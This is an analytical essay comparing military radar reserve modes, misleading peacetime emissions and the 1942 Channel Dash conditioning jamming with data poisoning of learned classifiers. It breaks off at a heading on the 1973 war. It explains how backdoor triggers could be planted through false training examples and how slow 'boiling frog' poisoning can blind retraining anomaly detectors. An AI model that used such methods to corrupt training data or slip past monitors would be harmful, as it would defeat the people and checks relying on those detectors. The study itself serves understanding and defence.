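# War reserve modes and misleading peacetime radar signals as a precedent for poisoning training data

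## How radar libraries are built and how they can be made wrong

A radar finds objects by sending out radio energy and timing the echoes. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up that energy, often from beyond the range at which the radar can detect objects, because the signal only has to travel one way to the listener, while an echo requires a round trip. Armed forces therefore record one another's radars in peacetime. This gives them electronic intelligence (ELINT), which is information from intercepting and analysing signals other than communications, chiefly radar. They use it to build an emitter library, a store of descriptions of known radars and other devices that send out radio energy (emitters). In war, a receiver in an aircraft compares each signal it picks up with that library, shows the crew which radar is pointing at them and, in many aircraft, selects a jamming response.

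Radar libraries are vulnerable because the opponent supplies the data. A radar's owner decides when to switch it on and in which mode, and so can keep some modes for war, operate it untypically in peacetime, or transmit signals meant to mislead whoever is recording. A program that learns to recognise radars from recorded examples has the same weakness, and machine-learning researchers call deliberate attacks on such examples data poisoning. Whether the military practice is a real precedent for data poisoning depends on what each does to the data, and therefore on how a library is built.

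### From pulses to a named radar

Most military radars transmit in short pulses. A receiver measures each pulse and records it in a pulse descriptor word. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) lists the record's five standard fields: time of arrival, radio frequency, pulse width (how long the pulse lasts), angle of arrival and amplitude (how strong it is). Frequency and pulse width are properties of the radar, but angle and amplitude depend heavily on where the radar and receiver are, so they are more useful for sorting pulses than for identifying their source.

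Two of a radar's most revealing features can only be measured over several pulses. A listener works out the pulse repetition interval, or time between pulses, from successive arrival times, and the scan pattern, or the way the radar moves its beam, from the rise and fall in amplitude. A search radar that turns once every ten seconds produces a burst of strong pulses at the listener's receiver every ten seconds. A radar that has locked on to an aircraft keeps its beam there, so the signal the aircraft receives stays at nearly the same strength. The difference matters a great deal to aircrew because a steady signal can mean that a radar has locked on to them.

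To extract either feature, the receiver has to work out which pulses came from which radar, which engineers call de-interleaving. Suppose one radar pulses every 1,000 microseconds, at 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and another every 700, at 150, 850, 1,550, 2,250 and 2,950. The receiver records all nine pulses in a single stream, where no two neighbouring pulses are 1,000 microseconds apart. A classical method is to count the gaps between all pairs of pulses and look for gaps that recur. Here a gap of 700 occurs four times and a gap of 1,000 three times. A gap of 1,400 also occurs three times, but the method has to discard it because it is just two 700-microsecond gaps end to end.

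This works on steady radars. Agnihotri and Kaur describe how it fails when a radar cycles through several intervals (stagger) or varies them irregularly (jitter), when the receiver misses pulses, and when many radars overlap. Their own system learns to place pulses from the same radar close together in an abstract space, then groups neighbours. It does not require the number of radars in advance. They tested it on synthetic recordings with up to 110 transmitters, of which about nine were active in an average window of 256 pulses. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect sorting, so the step before identification is still far from solved when many radars are transmitting.

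Researchers use synthetic recordings because governments keep the real ones secret. Simulation also lets them check an algorithm's answers, because the true source of every pulse is known. *Deinterleaving of Discrete Renewal Process Mixtures with Application to Electronic Support Measures* (2024), for example, simulates an airborne receiver among many radars drawn at random from a realistic library. Someone listening to real radars can't check the sorting this way. If the algorithm mistakenly merges two ordinary radars, the result may look like one radar with a timing pattern nobody has seen before, and that error can enter the library even when no opponent is trying to deceive the listener.

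The receiver compares each sorted pulse train with the library, where a simple entry is a set of limits. The entry for a coastal air-defence radar might run from 9.2 to 9.4 gigahertz in frequency, 0.8 to 1.2 microseconds in pulse width, 990 to 1,010 microseconds in pulse interval, and 8 to 12 seconds for one turn of the antenna. A train at 9.31 gigahertz with a width of 1 microsecond, an interval of 1,000 microseconds and a ten-second scan fits all four ranges, so the receiver displays the radar's name. Narrow limits miss a radar that has drifted or changed, but widening them makes the entry overlap with those of other radars, which the receiver may then confuse. If the coastal radar switches to an interval of 640 microseconds, it no longer fits its own entry, and the receiver shows either "unknown" or the nearest wrong name, depending on its design.

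This kind of matching identifies a type of radar, but listeners can sometimes recognise the individual set. The textbook chapter *Electronic and Information Warfare*, by the security engineer Ross Anderson, lists the features that can identify a radio transmitter: unintended frequency modulation, the shape of the signal as the transmitter switches on, the exact centre frequency, and the harmonics of the final amplifier. Changing a radar's pulse timing does not necessarily change any of these, so listeners may still recognise a radar whose signal no longer matches its library entry.

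### From interception to the aircraft

Suppose the coastal radar makes that switch, from 1,000 microseconds to 640, in peacetime, while a foreign reconnaissance aircraft is recording offshore. *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for all the services, describes what should happen next as part of reprogramming. This means changing electronic warfare equipment, usually its library or software, after a signal or threat has changed.

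The recording goes to intelligence centres and to "flagging" staffs, who check whether existing equipment would handle the signal correctly. In this case it would not, so they flag the signal. Analysts then check whether the new interval is an artefact of the receiver or the reporting chain, which the doctrine calls collector bias. If they rule that out, they must decide whether the radar has gained a new capability or has malfunctioned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this validation the most important step of the phase and say it depends on knowing how the radar is engineered and how its owner uses it in the field.

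That check can reject true signals as well as false ones. It has a fair chance of catching a false signal that the radar's hardware could not plausibly produce. But a single genuine observation of a mode reserved for war looks much like a fault, and an analyst under pressure to keep the library clean has some reason to discard it. Collector bias is an error on the listener's own side, so a test for it would not catch a real transmission that the opponent staged and the receiver recorded accurately.

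The pulses also need a label, which here is the type of radar believed to have sent them. Analysts infer the type from where the signal came from, photographs, and the ship or missile battery nearby. *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), a US Air Force instruction to its commands, uses the term "electronic fit" for the link between a radar, its weapon system and the platform that carries them, and requires databases of these links for each region. The label can be wrong even when every measurement is right. For example, a genuine missile-guidance radar on an unexpected ship may be labelled as the radar that ship usually carries.

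Under the same instruction, the National Air Intelligence Center built a single worldwide database of emitter parameters from its own analyses and data from other technical intelligence centres, the National Security Agency and the Air Force's information warfare centre, and checked it for accuracy. Interception was the main source, but the centre also entered predictions of what foreign radars might do in war. The US Air Force used the database for warning receivers and also for buying and testing equipment, developing tactics, training crews, planning missions and allocating weapons, so an error in one entry could affect all of these uses.

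Each aircraft carries a mission data file, a smaller version of the library with set responses, which a unit loads into that particular aircraft. The 2020 doctrine describes tailoring such data to a region, which usually reduces the number of threats in memory. The receiver then works faster and shows fewer ambiguous results. Presumably, though, a radar that turns up outside its expected region may be missing from the file even if the main library has a good entry for it.

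The staff who flagged the coastal radar's new interval report how it affects each type of friendly equipment. The service that owns the equipment then picks a remedy, usually starting with tactics, such as keeping away from the radar, because software and hardware changes take longer. Engineers write the new library entry, test it in simulation, on the bench or on a range, and send it to the units. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) judged this process too slow for radars that change their behaviour through software and wanted it cut to minutes or seconds. At that speed, people would have little time to raise the doubts about validation and labelling just described.

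### What doctrine means by a war reserve mode

In ordinary usage, a war reserve mode is a secret way of operating equipment, held back for use in war. US doctrine calls these "wartime reserve modes", or WARM. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define them in the 2020 glossary as characteristics and operating procedures that help a force if they are "unknown to, or misunderstood by, opposing commanders before they are used", but that an opponent could exploit or neutralise if it knew about them in advance. The definition covers weapons, radios, navigation aids, countermeasures and threat-recognition equipment as well as radar.

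The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012) listed wartime reserve modes among the principal activities of electronic warfare. The 2020 publication that replaced it renamed the field "electromagnetic warfare" but kept the definition of reserve modes, including the words quoted above. The doctrine's own timetable called for another revision by May 2025, so the wording may have changed since.

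If a mode is "unknown", the opponent's library has no entry for it. If it is "misunderstood", the library may well contain recordings of it, but with the wrong label or purpose attached. The text includes misunderstanding as a condition that makes a mode useful, without specifying how it arises. This does not amount to permission to plant false signals, since an analyst can misunderstand a radar without being deceived.

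US doctrine once had separate terms for more active forms of deception. "Manipulative" electromagnetic deception meant altering one's own telltale emissions, and "simulative" deception meant imitating friendly capabilities, real or invented. The 2012 publication removed both terms from the Defense Department's dictionary but kept the general category of electromagnetic deception on its list of activities. The removal is poor evidence of whether the practices stopped or continued. However, current doctrinal vocabulary is rather vague about misleading a listener in peacetime, though it is precise about holding modes back.

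### Lookup tables and learned classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a signal, to one of several categories. The set of limits for the coastal radar is a crude classifier whose rules were written by a person. A learned classifier gets its rules from examples. Engineers give it many recorded pulse trains, each with a label, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until the program's answers mostly agree with the labels. Researchers have applied several generations of neural network to radar identification, as the bibliography of *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (2020) shows. But in 2023 Vedula and colleagues still treated "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which a combat aircraft learns and adapts in flight, as something for the US Air Force to work towards.

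Corrupting the data affects the two designs differently. A false entry in a lookup table affects signals that fall within its limits, and an engineer who comes to distrust the entry can read, correct or delete it. A learned classifier has no separate entry for the coastal radar. All the training examples jointly set the boundaries between categories, so false examples of one radar can shift its boundaries with neighbouring categories. Fixing this usually means finding the bad examples and training the classifier again.

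They also differ in what happens to a signal that belongs nowhere. A common form of learned classifier computes a score s for each known radar type and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(type k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The sum in the denominator covers only the known radar types, so their probabilities always add up to one. Suppose there are three known types, and a signal scores 2, 0 and −1 against them. The formula gives the top-scoring type a probability of 84 per cent. It gives the same 84 per cent if the signal came from a fourth type that nobody has recorded, because the sum has no term for "none of these".

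Open-set recognition tries to fix this by allowing a classifier to label an input "unknown" instead of forcing it into a known category. If the coastal radar's 640-microsecond interval lies far from every training example, an open-set classifier labels the emitter unknown, whereas a closed-set classifier would label it a harmless weather radar. Agnihotri and Kaur's grouping method can similarly leave stray pulses in a noise category, and it does not fix the number of emitters in advance. An "unknown" label is useful, but the crew still won't know which jamming technique will work.

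Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen without an attacker. A classifier trained on recordings from a quiet desert border will perform worse near a busy coast, where ferries, airports and warships all transmit at once. War also causes a shift, because frightened operators use their radars differently. A reserve mode adds a shift whose form and timing the opponent chooses.

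Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data so that the resulting model makes errors the attacker wants. A navy could do this with radar by fitting unarmed patrol boats with transmitters that copy the pulse timing of its missile-guidance radar, then sending them past foreign listening posts for two years. The listeners would see patrol boats and label the signals as navigation radar. Their next classifier, trained on these labels, would then misidentify missile-guidance radar as navigation radar in war. The navy would not need access to the listeners' computers, because the listeners would attach the false labels themselves.

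A backdoor is a narrower result in which a model learns to err only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. In the same scheme, the patrol boats might create a trigger by dropping every sixteenth pulse. If the listeners also hold plenty of correctly labelled guidance signals without the gap, the classifier may learn to identify guidance radars correctly except when every sixteenth pulse is missing. It would then pass any test that used ordinary recordings, and the navy would add the gap to its guidance signals when it wanted them misidentified. Experiments would be needed to show whether a classifier would learn so fine a distinction from signals sent over the air, with noise and lost pulses.

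### Four things a radar's owner can do

According to Anderson's chapter, deception works only if the deceiver is clear about who or what to deceive, about what, and for how long. Applying this to a radar library gives four methods of deception, which differ in what they leave in the listener's records.

Withholding means that the owner keeps a real mode or signature out of an opponent's data by not showing it. The coastal radar never uses its 640-microsecond interval where a foreign receiver might detect it, so the library has a correct entry for the 1,000-microsecond mode but none for the 640-microsecond mode. This is the classic reserve mode. An open-set classifier offers some protection because it may flag the new mode as unfamiliar.

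The owner can show an unrepresentative signature by operating the radar openly but always at reduced power, on a small part of its frequency range, or with its simplest scan. Similarly, an aircraft can be made to look larger on radar in peacetime than it will in war. The listener's recordings are genuine and correctly labelled, and the error is to assume that the radar will behave in war as it did in peacetime. This is worse for the listener than having no entry in the library, because nothing in a well-filled entry shows that data is missing, and the listener may set limits too narrowly around the recorded values.

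Sending false signals goes further. A misleading emission is one sent so that an opponent who records it will draw a false conclusion, as with the patrol boats. Once the listener labels the recording, the data contain something untrue. Open-set recognition is then of little use, because the wartime signal resembles the false examples already in the library. This method is also the hardest to carry out. The signal has to reach the right receivers, survive validation and attract the wrong label, often enough to count against whatever genuine recordings the listener already has. The deception that the 2020 doctrine illustrates is mostly more immediate, such as feeding false signals into an enemy radar to avoid being targeted in a fight. That spoils the radar's measurements for a few minutes but need not leave a trace in anyone's library.

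Finally, the owner can condition the listener to a changed signal environment so that a later, hostile change seems normal. This targets the listener's sense of what is routine more than any single library entry. If odd bursts of interference come every evening for months and nothing follows, operators stop reporting them, and software that updates its baseline from recent data will similarly raise its threshold. The Joint Chiefs of Staff mention "EA conditioning" (EA is electromagnetic attack, which includes jamming) as one reason to degrade an enemy system, but only in passing, so this is weak evidence of how often forces do it.

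A navy could combine these methods by withholding its best mode, running the radar at half power in the meantime, and sending out a few false signals. The methods should still be considered separately, because the evidence for them is very uneven and they call for different defences. A listener who suspects false examples can search the training data for them and remove them. That search won't reveal a withheld mode, because every recording is genuine and the data simply lacks examples of that mode.

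Withholding, the best-documented method, may not count as poisoning, because it puts no false example into the data. The definition given above requires the attacker to alter or add something, so it would class withholding as a cause of distribution shift rather than as poisoning. A looser definition, covering any deliberate control over what an opponent can learn from, would include withholding, but also a great deal of ordinary military secrecy. The choice of definition matters if withholding and false emission cause different failures, which has to be determined from the cases.

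## The gradual jamming before the Channel Dash, 1942

In early 1942 German forces jammed British coastal radar lightly at first and then more heavily. This conditioning was meant to make jamming seem routine by 12 February, when the battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* sailed up the English Channel in daylight on their way from Brest, in western France, to Germany. The British called the voyage the Channel Dash, and it was a public humiliation for them.

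Byford's *'Executive Fuller!'*, a study of the Royal Air Force's part in the affair, credits the gradual jamming to General Wolfgang Martini, the Luftwaffe's director of communications. The German plan depended on surprise, so Martini had to blind the radars on the English coast. But operators can see that something is wrong with a jammed radar even when they can't see what the jamming hides. The Admiralty already expected the ships to move, and a sudden burst of heavy interference would have been a good reason to send an aircraft to look. Martini therefore increased the length and strength of the jamming in small steps. On the day of the dash, two Heinkel He 111s with jamming equipment added to the noise from the coastal stations.

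A noise jammer transmits on the radar's own frequency, raising the background noise until it hides faint echoes. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of the target's distance, so a jammer at a fixed site has to become 16 times as strong to halve the range at which the radar can detect a given ship. Small increases in power would therefore each reduce that range only slightly, and an operator could easily blame the loss on the weather or a worn component.

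### How long the build-up lasted

Byford puts the jamming period at two weeks. The RAF's anniversary article *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) dates the start of low-power jamming to early February, which leaves twelve days at most. The Canadian War Museum, in a caption to its online history of Canadian radar, gives only three days.

*Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of Stephen Roskill's official history of the war at sea, is probably the best evidence. Roskill writes there that by 12 February the jamming had been intermittent "for some weeks", which is hard to reconcile with three days but fits two weeks or somewhat more. The museum gives no source for its figure, which might cover only the last and heaviest stage.

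However, Roskill says only that the jamming in those weeks was intermittent, not that it was getting stronger. The evidence that the British had grown used to interference is therefore better than the evidence that Martini increased it on a careful schedule, which comes from later accounts. Those accounts also give different purposes for the increase, though they could both be true. According to the RAF article, the slow increase was meant to disguise the source of the jamming. Byford says Martini wanted to desensitise the operators, which is the only one of the two purposes that counts as conditioning.

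### What the operators treated as normal

The German ships had been at sea for more than ten hours when, at about 9.20 a.m., the jamming of the coastal stations began again. According to *Coastal Warfare*, the British attached no particular significance to it until it became continuous an hour later. McMurtrie's summary of the official enquiry, in *Why 'Scharnhorst' and 'Gneisenau' Escaped* (1946), puts the delay at about two hours. The government kept the enquiry's report secret during the war. Clement Attlee told the House of Commons in March 1942 that its technical detail would help the enemy (Hansard, 1942).

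The operators had learned to ignore interference that came and went without consequences. If Roskill's timing is right, they still found continuous interference odd. The conditioning seems to have concealed the start of the German operation, then stopped working once the jamming became continuous.

They had also grown used to German aircraft. Between 8.25 and 10.00 a.m. British radar showed aircraft north of Le Havre, where the ships then were, but *Coastal Warfare* says such plots were common and nobody recognised their significance. Byford counts 450 practice flights for the operation between 22 January and 10 February. These were meant to rehearse the fighter cover, but they may also have made the British more used to a busy sky over the Channel.

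Some people did notice the change in the jamming. Byford reports that British watch officers who voiced suspicion about the unusual level of noise were called "scaremongers". AirVectors, a hobby history website that cites no source for the story, says that a British Army officer took his warning to R. V. Jones, the scientific intelligence chief, after his own superiors ignored it. Jones sent engineers to Dover, but they arrived only in time to watch the ships go by. Even without that story, the scaremonger label suggests that the problem was partly organisational. An officer who has seen a colleague mocked for reporting interference will probably wait for stronger evidence before reporting it himself.

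### The radar that saw the ships

The jamming did not affect a new naval radar, the Type 271, at Swingate on the cliffs above Dover, because it worked on a different frequency. NavWeaps' *OOB WWII Cerberus*, a detailed list of the forces and events, records that the set detected three large echoes at about 10 a.m., 60 miles away and moving at 25 knots. The echoes matched the number of large German ships and, approximately, their speed.

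According to the RAF article, however, the British at first identified these plots as air-sea rescue aircraft. The plots were accurate but mislabelled, and the error required no German deception. A correctly recorded signal can be filed under the wrong name in a radar library in the same way. *Coastal Warfare*'s account of the morning omits the Swingate plots and describes only the misunderstood aircraft north of Le Havre, so later accounts may have confused the two.

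Squadron Leader Bill Igoe corrected the label when he came on duty as senior controller at Biggin Hill, the fighter headquarters for that sector. He reasoned that 25 knots was too fast for a convoy of freighters and far too slow for aircraft, but about right for large warships, and he knew the ships at Brest might leave any day. He warned his superiors at No. 11 Group, which controlled the fighters in south-east England, and sent two Spitfires to look.

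Igoe had a measurement from a radar outside the jammed band and a physical limit, the speed of aircraft, that weeks of interference could not alter, so he did not need to decide whether the jamming was suspicious. Byford describes how a second unjammed set, the radar of the coastal guns at South Foreland, tracked the ships through the jamming later that day as they passed Cap Gris Nez. The guns fired 33 rounds and all missed, because the gunners could not see where their shells were landing.

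### How much the jamming mattered

The most serious failures came the night before, and none of the accounts attributes them to the jamming. The RAF had three patrol lines of radar-equipped Hudson aircraft to detect the ships leaving. On the first line, off Brest, a radar failure left a gap in the early evening, and a later aircraft came within range of the ships for a few minutes without detecting them. On the second, the radar failed and the aircraft returned to base. Coastal Command, which ran the RAF's maritime patrols, sent no replacement and did not tell Admiral Ramsay at Dover. Byford says a station commander worried about fog recalled the aircraft on the third line just before the ships came within range, but *Coastal Warfare* says this patrol worked normally and the ships never came within its range.

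By morning, Byford writes, British commanders assumed that the ships were still in harbour and had relaxed the readiness of their forces. On 2 February the Admiralty had correctly predicted a dash up the Channel, but British planners wrongly expected the Germans to pass Dover in the dark. A quiet night therefore made an attempt that day seem less likely.

Two pairs of Spitfires finally came upon the ships at 10.42 a.m. One pair did not report what it had seen until it landed at 11.09. Byford blames the delay on the secrecy around the British plan, Operation Fuller, and strict orders to keep radio silence, but *Coastal Warfare* says that a radio message could not have got through from aircraft flying so low. The British did not begin to organise their attacks until nearly 11.30.

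Secrecy did harm after that. Only a few senior officers in each RAF command knew what "Fuller" meant, and the leader of one torpedo-bomber squadron took off without knowing the codeword's meaning or his target. No single RAF officer was in charge of the whole plan. Days earlier, the acting head of Bomber Command had withdrawn 200 of the 300 bombers set aside for it without telling the Air Ministry, the navy or the other commands. That afternoon 242 bombers took off, but low cloud and rain prevented all except 39 from finding the ships.

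A perfect response to the jamming at 9.20 would therefore have gained the British about two hours at most. That was a small part of the time the ships spent undetected, but it might still have mattered because the weather was getting worse and the bombers needed hours to prepare. Byford thinks that an attack even one hour earlier might have caught the *Scharnhorst* while she was stopped after hitting a mine at 2.31 p.m. According to McMurtrie's summary, the enquiry agreed that the British could have found the ships sooner if they had understood the interference, but doubted that the available forces could have crippled the ships even with full warning. Jamming contributed to the late detection, but on this evidence it was not the main cause of the escape.

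The effect of the conditioning is also hard to separate from that of the jamming itself. The noise on 12 February would have hidden echoes on the affected radars even if the operators had never seen jamming before. The earlier jamming can explain only why they were slow to investigate it.

### Slow poisoning of a system that relearns what is normal

Before the Channel Dash, the Germans were transmitting wartime noise aimed at the judgement of the people watching British radar screens. They were not transmitting a false radar signature in peacetime for the British to record, so this is not an example of a poisoned radar library. The closer comparison is with an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Many such programs keep relearning from recent data because normal activity changes, and an attacker can exploit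 this by changing it slowly.

A simple detector shows how. Suppose it keeps a running average of the noise on a radar, currently 10 units, and raises an alarm when a day's noise is more than 3 units above the average. A jump to 20 sets it off at once. But suppose the detector updates its average each day by moving it one-fifth of the way towards the new reading:

new average = old average + (reading − old average) / 5

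An attacker who always transmits exactly 3 units above the average raises no alarm and moves the average up by 0.6 a day. After twelve days the average is 17.2, so a reading of 20 passes as normal.

If the detector instead gave equal weight to every day on record, and started with 100 days of normal readings, the same attacker would need more than two and a half years. But the detector would then be just as slow to adjust to a harmless change.

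Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied this kind of attack on programs that watch for anomalies in computer networks. Their target used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a set of measurements. In this case the measurements were the volumes of traffic on the network's links. If y is the vector of traffic volumes at one moment, with the averages subtracted, and the columns of P hold the main patterns, then the part that the patterns do not explain is

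r = y − PPᵀy

The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of r exceeds a threshold. A flood of hostile traffic normally makes r large. To prevent this, the attacker adds varying amounts of useless traffic, called chaff, along the route of the planned attack while the detector is collecting its training data. PCA extracts the main patterns of variation in that data, so traffic on that route becomes one of them. When the flood comes, P already accounts for much of it and r stays small.

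In the "boiling frog" attack, the attacker adds a little chaff before the first round of retraining and more before each later round. The name comes from the false story that a frog will not jump out of slowly heated water. Each retrained model accepts slightly more than the last, so the attacker avoids the conspicuous burst of chaff that a single-round attack would need. Rubinstein and colleagues found that moderate amounts of chaff could substantially improve an attacker's chance of escaping detection. Their defence was a version of PCA built on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme readings on the model.

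*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) later tested slow poisoning against a harder target, autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input and raise an alarm when the reproduction is too far off. These detectors were designed for industrial control systems and kept learning while in use. In a simple test, the normal signal was a sine wave and the alarm threshold was 0.2. The attacker fed in a series of signals that changed step by step from the normal wave to a distorted one. This worked for small distortions. For larger ones, every attempt set off an alarm, either on the poisoned input or on a clean validation sample, a record of normal operation kept aside for checking the model. Detectors that looked at many short, overlapping stretches of the signal were even harder to poison. With the distortion placed at one part of the wave, neither of the two attack methods could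 get a significant attack through.

The clean sample works because a model that has learned to accept the distorted signal gets worse at reproducing the normal one. The British could have done something roughly similar by comparing each day's interference with logs from December 1941 as well as with the previous day's. A slow increase that looked trivial from day to day would then have stood out, if the logs were good enough and the jamming had not already begun by that December.

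The comparison with people has limits. A poisoned detector no longer registers the attack as unusual, but some British officers did notice the strange noise and were ridiculed. Retraining a model would not fix that. Martini also could not see the British screens, whereas an attacker on a computer network may be able to work out roughly where the alarm threshold lies. Another unsourced story on AirVectors shows how much that difference can matter. When German jammers on Sicily blinded the radars defending Malta in early 1942, Jones told the operators to keep transmitting as if nothing were wrong, and the Germans concluded that their jamming did not work and stopped.

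## Reserve modes in the Cold War and the effort to predict them

American listeners in the Cold War had years to record Soviet radars in peacetime. *Soviet Radars Disclose Clues to Doctrine*, a Cold War article that a website posted in 2020, describes the Soviet Union displaying its radar technology daily to American satellites and to aircraft near its borders. But peacetime recordings leave out whatever a radar's owner does only in war. The owner keeps some of that secret, and some doesn't happen until someone fires a weapon.

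### Signals that only a missile launch produces

During the Vietnam War, older versions of the SA-2, a Soviet surface-to-air missile, were familiar because American aircraft regularly faced them over North Vietnam. Soohoo explains why the newest version was much harder to study in *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned*, an article from the war that the CIA later declassified. Only the Soviet Union and a few allies, notably East Germany, had that version, and they seldom fired it where anyone could intercept its signals.

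Analysts wanted two signals that only the missile produced, so they couldn't collect them by listening to the ground radar. One came from the proximity fuze, which sends out radio energy and sets off the warhead when the target is close. Anyone who knows the fuze's characteristics can make the warhead explode at a harmless distance. The other came from a beacon, which answers the guidance transmitter on the ground so that the radar's computer can locate the missile. If a jammer drowns out the beacon, the computer may steer the missile the wrong way.

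Soviet crews did give listeners one small chance about once every six months, when they used a mobile van to test each missile's fuze, beacon and autopilot. The test equipment connected by cable, but a few thousandths of a watt still leaked from the missile's antennas, perhaps for only a few seconds per missile and on a schedule the listeners did not know. Soohoo's solution was an unattended station with a four-foot dish. It swept the likely frequencies every few seconds, day and night, while a computer tested each signal and printed the promising ones on paper tape.

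The article includes a sample calculation of whether such a station could hear the fuze. It uses decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, and dBm, which means decibels above or below a thousandth of a watt. A 2.5-watt fuze signal that leaves the missile in an unfavourable direction and crosses 12 miles arrives at

34 − 7 − 136 − 3 = −112 dBm

The four terms are the fuze's power, the weakness of its antenna in that direction, the loss over distance, and the polarisation mismatch between the two antennas. The station could recognise anything stronger than −126 dBm, so the signal has 14 dB to spare, a factor of 25. However, this assumes the fuze transmits 2.5 watts, roughly what a working one would. If only 3 milliwatts escaped during a test, the signal would be about 15 dB too weak, and the station would have to be within about two miles of the missile to recognise it.

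The computer also needed a description of a signal that nobody had recorded. Soohoo drew one up from American practice, older Soviet fuzes and the state of the art. He expected a frequency near 3.7 or 9 gigahertz but allowed for anything from 3.2 to 4 and from 7.5 to 10.5, and he left open whether the fuze sent pulses or a continuous wave. He was wary of American analogies because Soviet designers often did things differently even when they understood the American way. Such wide limits made false alarms more likely, since an ordinary radar's signal could easily fall inside them.

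The fuze signal was missing because fuzes transmit in flight and flights were rare, so the Soviets did not need to hide anything. With a war reserve mode, the owner could transmit the signal in peacetime but chooses not to. An analyst looking at the gap could not tell an idle signal from a withheld one, and neither could a classifier trained on the recordings.

### A policy on reserve modes

By 1987 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had turned this choice into formal policy. The US Air Force's 1994 instruction on reprogramming lists the documents it implements, including a *WARM Implementation Plan* of 10 October 1987 and a policy memorandum titled *Wartime Reserve Modes (WARM)* of 13 July 1990. An implementation plan usually follows a decision, so the policy may be older. The titles are good evidence that the Joint Chiefs regulated reserve modes across the services, but they do not show which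 equipment had such modes or how strictly crews kept them off the air.

The 1994 instruction covers foreign reserve modes more fully than American ones. It made the Air Force's intelligence chief responsible for seeing that the National Air Intelligence Center "continues to predict" enemy reserve modes, with help from the Defense Intelligence Agency and other technical centres, which suggests that the work was already under way. On request, the centre had to predict everything a foreign system could do, including its reserve modes, and report the results through the same worldwide database that engineers used to make mission data files. The flying commands had to keep their requirements for these predictions up to date.

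The Air Force also prepared for predictions to fail. In war, analysts at the air operations centre would look for familiar radars sending unusual signals and for changes in "reserve and wartime parameters". If a threat change left aircraft dangerously exposed, the reprogramming centres would work around the clock until an emergency fix was ready. The target for a change that was urgent but not an emergency was ten days. The Air Force rehearsed the process at least once a year in a worldwide exercise nicknamed SERENE BYTE.

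A predicted mode is an odd entry in an emitter library because it rests on an argument, while most entries rest on a signal that somebody received. The instruction does not explain how a user of the database could tell the two apart. A correct prediction removes the surprise, but a wrong one puts a false entry into the library without any effort by the enemy. Engineers take much the same risk when they lack recordings of a signal and train a classifier on simulated examples instead.

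### Working out a radar from its parts

The reasoning behind such predictions is easiest to follow in a case where the analysts succeeded. Gray's *Crystal Balls and Glass Bottles*, another declassified CIA article, traces the Soviet early-warning radar that NATO called Tall King back to a single component the Americans had heard of about seven years before the radar appeared.

In the summer of 1952, American intelligence officers met a German engineer near Frankfurt who had recently returned from Leningrad, where the Soviets had put him to work at the Svetlana factory after the war. He described an expensive project to develop an unusually large radar tube, the component that generates the power for the pulses. It would produce very high power at wavelengths of about a metre, and the fraction of time it spent transmitting would be several times what was then common. Earlier returnees had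 reported the same project. American designers were concentrating on much shorter wavelengths, because long ones give poor resolution, so the tube suggested a radar they would probably not have built.

The Soviets kept their military radars secret but published specifications for many of the tubes inside them. In 1954 the Americans obtained, with some difficulty, a Soviet catalogue that listed a tube called the GI-5B. The tube's listed figures matched the engineer's description almost exactly. East German specialists saw the Svetlana factory making it in 1956, and a copy of their trip report reached the Americans. A year or two later American specialists toured the production line and noticed that the factory was making the tube remarkably fast for such a specialised part. The analysts now expected a new air-defence radar that would operate between 150 and 200 megahertz and detect small,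 high-flying aircraft at long range. The Tall King radar entered service in 1959, operating at 169 to 175 megahertz.

The catalogue also put rough limits on how the radar could behave. A radar's duty cycle is the fraction of the time it spends transmitting:

duty cycle = pulse width / pulse interval

The published figures for the GI-5B were a pulse of 11 microseconds and a maximum duty cycle of 0.0033. A radar sending pulses of that length would have to leave at least 3,300 microseconds between them, long enough for an echo to return from about 500 kilometres away. The limit also applies to modes that the owner has never switched on, so analysts can use it to infer something about a reserve mode before anyone detects it.

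A tube's specification gives only limited information about a radar's signals, though. Tall King's measured pulses, at 8 to 12 microseconds, slightly exceeded the published length. More seriously, the specification does not show whether the pulses will come at steady or irregular intervals, or how the antenna will scan.

By early 1963, two newer tubes had persuaded analysts that the Soviets were planning very large fixed radars in the same band, probably to track missiles and satellites. Other specialists told them this was impossible. American tests in the Pacific had shown that high-altitude nuclear explosions black out radio at lower frequencies, so the specialists argued that no sensible designer would build a missile-defence radar below 500 megahertz. Their evidence about radio was good, but the Soviets built such radars anyway, and in 1967 the Hen House radars began transmitting between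 154 and 162 megahertz.

The Soviets published less about shorter wavelengths, and the Americans relied more on human sources. A Czech electronics expert who emigrated to the United States in 1964 had visited Soviet factories on business. He described very powerful tubes for wavelengths around 18 centimetres, which no known Soviet radar was likely to use. A suitable radar, the Back Net air-defence radar, appeared the following year.

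Getting hold of the equipment is more direct than any of this. Engineers with a working radar can try settings that its owner never used near a foreign receiver. The US Air Force instruction called for the intelligence centre to let reprogramming staff examine foreign equipment and arrange ground and air tests against it. But a captured set may be an export version that lacks some of the original's modes, and the owner of a software-controlled radar can add new modes after the loss.

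Gray picked his cases with hindsight, and he admits that attempts to predict particular systems will rarely succeed. His cases also all involve new radars that needed new hardware, whereas a reserve mode on an existing radar may need no new component. But the Soviets would have found it hard to mislead the analysts about Tall King, because they would have had to plant consistent false evidence in an engineer's memory, a printed catalogue and a factory that two groups of foreign specialists had seen.

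### The SA-6 in the 1973 war

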